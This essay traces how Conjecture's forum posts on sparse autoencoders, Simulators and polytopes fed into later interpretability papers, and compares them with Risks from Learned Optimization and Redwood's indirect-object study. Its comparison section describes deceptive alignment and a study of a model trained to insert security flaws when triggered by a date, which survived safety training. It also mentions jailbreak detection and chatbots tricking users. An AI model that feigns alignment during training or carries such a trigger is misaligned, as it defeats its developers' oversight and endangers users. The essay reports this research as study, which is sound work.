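In September 2022, researchers at Anthropic proposed an explanation called superposition. A network may represent more concepts, or features, than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a pattern spread over many neurons. The patterns overlap, but this does little harm as long as only a few features are active at once.

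A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the packing. Its first half turns the activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. Its second half adds up the directions of the few active features to rebuild the original activations. For an activation *x*, training minimizes

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *cᵢ*,

where *x̂* is the rebuilt activation, *cᵢ* is the strength of feature *i*, and λ is the price of using features. If λ is too low, the autoencoder uses many features at once and they stay mixed up. If λ is too high, it uses too few to rebuild anything.

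Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* tested whether a sparse autoencoder finds the true features or just some set that rebuilds the data well. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers made artificial data. They drew random directions to serve as features, twice as many as the data had dimensions, and made each data point by adding a few of them together. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together, as they probably do in real text. The researchers then trained an autoencoder on the data without giving it any information about the directions.

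The researchers scored the autoencoder by matching each true direction to the most similar learned one and averaging the similarities, where 1 is a perfect match. The autoencoder recovered the true directions across a nearly tenfold range of λ. It recovered nearly all of them even when it had eight times as many features as it needed. This surprised the researchers, who had thought it might rebuild the data accurately from the wrong directions. Others working on the problem had also been unsure.

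The second half of the post was less successful. The researchers applied the method to a small six-layer language model and looked for indirect signs that it was working. For example, two autoencoders of different sizes should find the same features if both are right, but are unlikely to agree if they are wrong. The autoencoders often found different features, and the researchers couldn't tell whether any were real. They also worried that using the method on the largest models might cost more than training those models, and they discussed whether to continue.

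They published mainly to let others know that the simplest version of the method works on artificial data. They left out the code to save time.

### From the post to two papers

Other researchers posted a replication on artificial data on June 2, 2023, and one on small language models two weeks later. In September, several of the people involved released *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). The paper described its method as "building on" the post and cited the post's experiments as evidence that the sparsity penalty can recover true features.

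"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" added the evidence about language models that Conjecture's post lacked. The researchers trained autoencoders on two open models, the larger with 410 million parameters, and used GPT-4 to score how interpretable the features were. GPT-4 read passages that activated a feature, wrote a description of it, and then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other text. The features scored far better than single neurons or the directions found by older statistical methods, though this advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. One feature responded to apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next.

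Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) also found a mistake in Conjecture's post, which had divided the sparsity penalty by the number of features. This made it harder to find a good value of λ. Sharkey later recalled that Logan Smith, one of the paper's authors, had noticed the mistake while trying to use the method. The paper passed peer review, and they presented it at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

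Anthropic published a longer study, *Towards Monosemanticity*, in October 2023. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a tiny language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They concentrated on one set of 4,096 features, which included features for Arabic script and for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. When they repeated this on a separately trained model, the median feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match there, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This suggests that the features weren't just accidents of one training run.

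### How much the papers owed to the post

Cunningham and colleagues used the post directly, and Sharkey supervised their project. How much Anthropic owed to it is less clear.

Both groups started from Anthropic's 2022 paper on superposition, which had suggested this family of methods as one of three ways forward. The methods date from the 1990s, and another team had applied one to a transformer in 2021. Bricken and colleagues described the outside work as a parallel investigation. They wrote that Sharkey and his coauthors "deserve credit" for focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was exploring them as one of several approaches. Anthropic had also tried to build models without superposition, but gave up after finding that neurons could respond to unrelated things even in those models. It preferred autoencoders to more elaborate methods partly because they could handle very large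 datasets.

Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's paper, commented on a draft of Conjecture's post, which also cites his finding that a related kind of autoencoder learns sparse features. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a member of Cunningham's team wrote that both his team and Anthropic had followed the post's lead, but that he didn't know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. The post probably encouraged Anthropic to concentrate on a method it was already considering.

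In a later review of the post, Sharkey guessed that it had given this line of research "somewhere between 0.1 to 4 counterfactual months of progress." His range is wide and he was judging his own work, but even the top figure is modest. His guess implies that keeping the result private would have delayed the research by roughly a few days to a few months.

Sharkey thought the outcome partly justified Conjecture's policy of publishing "quick, scrappy results that optimize for impact rather than rigour," because two teams had been able to explore different directions at the same time. He added that critics had judged the policy too early, since some of its benefits take time to appear. He has a point about timing, as the anonymous critics wrote in June 2023, ten days after the first replication and three months before the first paper.

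He also had regrets about the post, which had offered "very weak, tentative evidence" that a small model contained more than 100,000 features. Many readers took the number more seriously than he intended, and he thought it would have been better to leave out either the number or the language model results. Anthropic's paper contains a similar misreading. It credits the post with finding a large set of features in a one-layer model. In fact, the model had six layers, and the researchers couldn't tell whether they had found real features.

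Researchers can cite a forum post, and some have cited this one. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) lists it among the sources of the method, and *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) gives it the same kind of reference entry as a conference paper. Others cite only the papers that followed. Where *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) introduces the method, it credits Bricken's and Cunningham's teams with showing that it worked on transformers and doesn't mention the post. A count of citations to the post would therefore understate its influence.

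### The method's reputation in 2025 and 2026

In 2024 Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and OpenAI applied them to GPT-4. Conjecture had feared that the method would be too expensive for large models, which proved too pessimistic. By October 2026 Lamsiyah and colleagues, from a university computer science department in Luxembourg, were able to survey 138 studies, including work on search, text classification and speech, which are far from the topics usually discussed on the Alignment Forum.

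By then many researchers expected less from the method. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether it helped with a practical task, recognizing when a user asks a chatbot for something harmful. They trained their detectors on some jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals) and tested them on others.

| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Simple linear classifier on the raw activations | Nearly perfect, even with new jailbreaks |
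| One autoencoder feature | Couldn't fit even the training examples |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Good on familiar jailbreaks, clearly worse on new ones |

*Google DeepMind's test of harmful-request detectors*

Retraining the autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. The team stopped prioritizing basic research on the method and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. The autoencoders helped the team spot misleading patterns in its training data, such as prompts in one dataset that ended in brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could do that about as well.

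*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* reported that common measures of feature quality were about the same for trained models and for models with random weights, which have learned nothing. A good score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model learned.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* returned to Conjecture's original question, using artificial data with known features. Three of four modern designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, although they accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. Conjecture's near-perfect recovery was apparently much easier on its own data than in general. Small changes in the settings also matter. In one experiment described by Lamsiyah and colleagues, an autoencoder recovered 98.4 percent of the true features when it could use 20 at a time, but only 23.4 percent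 when it could use 50.

The original penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of every feature it uses. A commenter on the post illustrated this with a single feature that has to reconstruct the number 2. If the feature has strength *c*, the loss is (2 − *c*)² + *c*, which is smallest at *c* = 1.5 rather than 2. Later designs avoid this bias by computing separately whether each feature is active and how strong it is.

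Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the method's usefulness depends on the task and on what it is compared with. For example, when researchers tried to make a model answer in a chosen language, a direction computed directly from the activations scored 84.5, while one computed from autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods changed different layers of the model, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap.

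Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) called them a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behavior, such as signs that a model knows it is being tested, but described two practical problems. Even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many of the features concern uninteresting things like syntax. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) introduced a method that describes activations in ordinary words, because the results of older tools need interpretation.

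Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from the larger hope of breaking a whole model down into parts that people could understand. Google DeepMind's team announced this change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that Anthropic's team now favored research likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

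Cammarata questions whether the method was needed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and others misread the early evidence for superposition. From preliminary checks of a modern language model, he estimates that about 90 percent of what its neurons respond to has one main meaning, often with small related offshoots. If he is right, researchers could have studied the neurons directly, though he calls this a working hypothesis.

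The post clearly reached the wider field, but its benefit to alignment now looks smaller than it did when Sharkey wrote his review. A few months' progress on a method is worth less if the method turns out to be one useful tool among several. The corrections also spread quickly, partly because researchers published them informally. Google DeepMind's team released its negative results as notes that it didn't think would make a good paper, and Anthropic asks readers to treat its updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

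### *Simulators* and the *Nature* paper

The pseudonymous author janus, who was two people according to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, posted *Simulators* in September 2022. Janus compared language models to a physics engine, rather than describing them as agents with goals or as tools that answer questions, as people often did. A physics engine has no goals of its own, but it can run a world containing characters who do. On this view, a chatbot that claims to be afraid of death is one character, or "simulacrum," that the model can produce.

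Two months later, Conjecture wrote that the post was popular but that experienced researchers, who already had their own intuitions about language models, hadn't found it helpful. Its critics said much the same, and neither side considered what the post might do for people outside the alignment community.

In May 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds released the preprint *Role play with large language models*, and *Nature* published it that November. Shanahan is a professor at Imperial College London and also worked at Google DeepMind. The paper cites *Simulators* and uses its terms "simulator" and "simulacra". It adds the more familiar idea of role play, which lets people describe a chatbot's apparent deception or fear without assuming that it has human motives.

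The paper's best example is the game of twenty questions. A person who thinks of an object and answers questions about it keeps the same object in mind throughout. If a chatbot plays and the user asks for its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. The model never settled on one object and could still play any of several characters, each of whom had thought of a different one.

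The authors also cautioned that knowing a chatbot was only playing a role is little comfort to a user it has tricked into sending real money to a real bank account. *Simulators* was much longer and more speculative.

This is the clearest case of a Conjecture forum post contributing to a paper in a leading journal. But the idea spread through existing connections. McDonell and Reynolds were affiliated with EleutherAI, the collective from which most of Conjecture's founders came, and had written about language models as generators of many possible worlds in 2021. Academics were also reaching similar ideas on their own. In December 2022 Jacob Andreas of MIT published a paper arguing that language models can represent the beliefs and goals of whoever might have written a text. Readers of *Nature* would probably have met some version of the idea without *Simulators*, though perhaps in different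 words.

### The polytope lens

Conjecture's polytope research is a useful comparison because Sharkey, Braun and Millidge also worked on it. It appeared on the Alignment Forum in September 2022 and as an arXiv paper that November.

In the simplest kind of network, a polytope is the set of all inputs that switch on the same neurons. Conjecture found that polytopes mix unrelated meanings less than neurons do. But ten neurons can have up to 1,024 on-off patterns, and each additional neuron can double that number, so a real model has too many polytopes to list and study one by one.

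Conjecture thought the best sign of progress in interpretability was "concrete things we can do differently" afterward. The polytope work failed that test because researchers could admire the idea but had nothing to do next. The sparse autoencoder post was rougher and half of its results were inconclusive, but it gave readers a simple method they could try on any open model. Giving readers something to try probably mattered more than whether either piece of work became a paper.

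Conjecture did little of the later work on these ideas. According to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, janus left in late 2022, and Sharkey and many of the other interpretability researchers left after the company turned to cognitive emulation. The research continued elsewhere because it was public, unlike the details of cognitive emulation.

### Two papers for comparison

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Evan Hubinger wrote with MIRI's Scott Garrabrant and three others in 2019, is about AI systems that training has turned into optimizers with their own goals. The authors called such a system a mesa-optimizer and compared it to humans. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but people want many other things, and some use contraception. Likewise, a trained AI might pursue a goal that only correlated with high scores during training. In the worst case they described,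 deceptive alignment, the system behaves well during training so that its developers won't change its goal.

MIRI hadn't given up on papers. "Risks from Learned Optimization" came out as both a series of forum posts and an arXiv paper within about a week, so we can't tell which version did more to spread its ideas.

Experiments took about two years to appear. In May 2021 Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch, Lee Sharkey and colleagues released a study of an AI trained on a video game in which the coin it had to collect was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ignored it and ran to the right. It could still play well, but it had learned the wrong goal. The peer-reviewed version appeared at a large conference in 2022 with another coauthor, David Krueger, who later urged alignment researchers to write papers. The experiment tested a related problem, because an AI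 can learn the wrong goal without being an optimizer.

In September 2023, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich used the term mesa-optimization in a study of how transformers learn from their prompts. The 2019 paper had described its most worrying case more than four years before anyone could test it on a capable language model. Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, returned to that case with colleagues in January 2024. They trained a language model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior.

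Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, published its study of indirect object identification more conventionally. Kevin Wang and four coauthors, including the former MIRI employee Buck Shlegeris, put the paper on arXiv in November 2022 and presented it at ICLR the next year. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". They traced the answer, "Bob," to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that "Alice" appears twice, others reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name, and the last group copies the remaining name.

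The anonymous critics thought this paper was more original and rigorous than either *Simulators* or the polytope work. They said the same of "Causal Scrubbing", which Redwood, a nonprofit known for its papers, published as a series of posts on the Alignment Forum. The critics wanted more papers, but they still admired this important informal work.

Other researchers soon used the indirect object task to test new methods. Cunningham and colleagues took their main technique from Conjecture's forum post and one of their main tests, the indirect object task, from Redwood's paper. They ran a model on one sentence and changed a few of the model's features to the values they would have had if the sentence had contained "Vanessa" instead of "Bob." They needed fewer changes to produce the new answer with autoencoder features than with an older statistical method. They chose the features with an automatic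 search method that Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the Redwood paper, had helped to develop.

### What a handful of successes can tell us

| Work | First public | An early use by others | Time between them | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder post | December 2022 | Replication, June 2023 | 6 months | Members of Cunningham's team |
| *Simulators* | September 2022 | Role-play preprint, May 2023 | 9 months | Shanahan and two EleutherAI researchers |
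| Polytope lens (post, then paper) | September 2022 | No widely used method | | |
| *Risks from Learned Optimization* (posts and paper) | June 2019 | Coin experiment, May 2021 | 2 years | Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues |
| Indirect object identification (paper) | November 2022 | Feature experiments, September 2023 | 10 months | Cunningham and colleagues |

*There may be earlier uses than the ones listed here*

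The two pieces that Conjecture released only as posts have the shortest delays, but this is poor evidence that posts spread faster. Training a small autoencoder is much easier than designing an experiment on a system with the wrong goal, and far more people were studying language models in 2023 than in 2019.

Total citations would also be a poor comparison, because they favor papers over forum posts. Redwood's paper contains both the task and the analysis, so it gets credit for both. Conjecture shares the credit for sparse autoencoders with two later papers that had much stronger evidence.

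In every case, some of the early follow-up came from people close to the original authors. Sharkey supervised Cunningham's project, McDonell and Reynolds came from EleutherAI, Conmy developed tools that built on his own paper, and Hubinger tested his own idea. Sharkey appears in three of the five cases. Forum posts seem to have reached this small community easily, and some of its members then wrote the papers that reached the wider field. As Krueger warned, an outsider with a good idea might have had much more trouble getting a post noticed.

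These examples are also here because people remember them. Conjecture published many other posts, and most had much less influence than the one on sparse autoencoders. Most conference papers have little influence either. A fair test would track every post from Conjecture's first year and a random sample of papers by similar groups for the same length of time. It would also have to count the hours spent on each, because posts that take two weeks can succeed less often than papers that take six months and still be the better use of time.

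Even that test would leave out research that nobody released. If Conjecture had kept its autoencoder result secret, historians would give Anthropic credit for the whole idea, and nobody would know that the field had lost up to four months. The loss would have been small because others were already close to the same result. Withholding an idea that nobody else was working on could delay the field by years, and MIRI's private program was more like that, since hardly anyone else was looking for a replacement for gradient descent. We can't estimate what the field lost without knowing whether the program found anything that others could have used.
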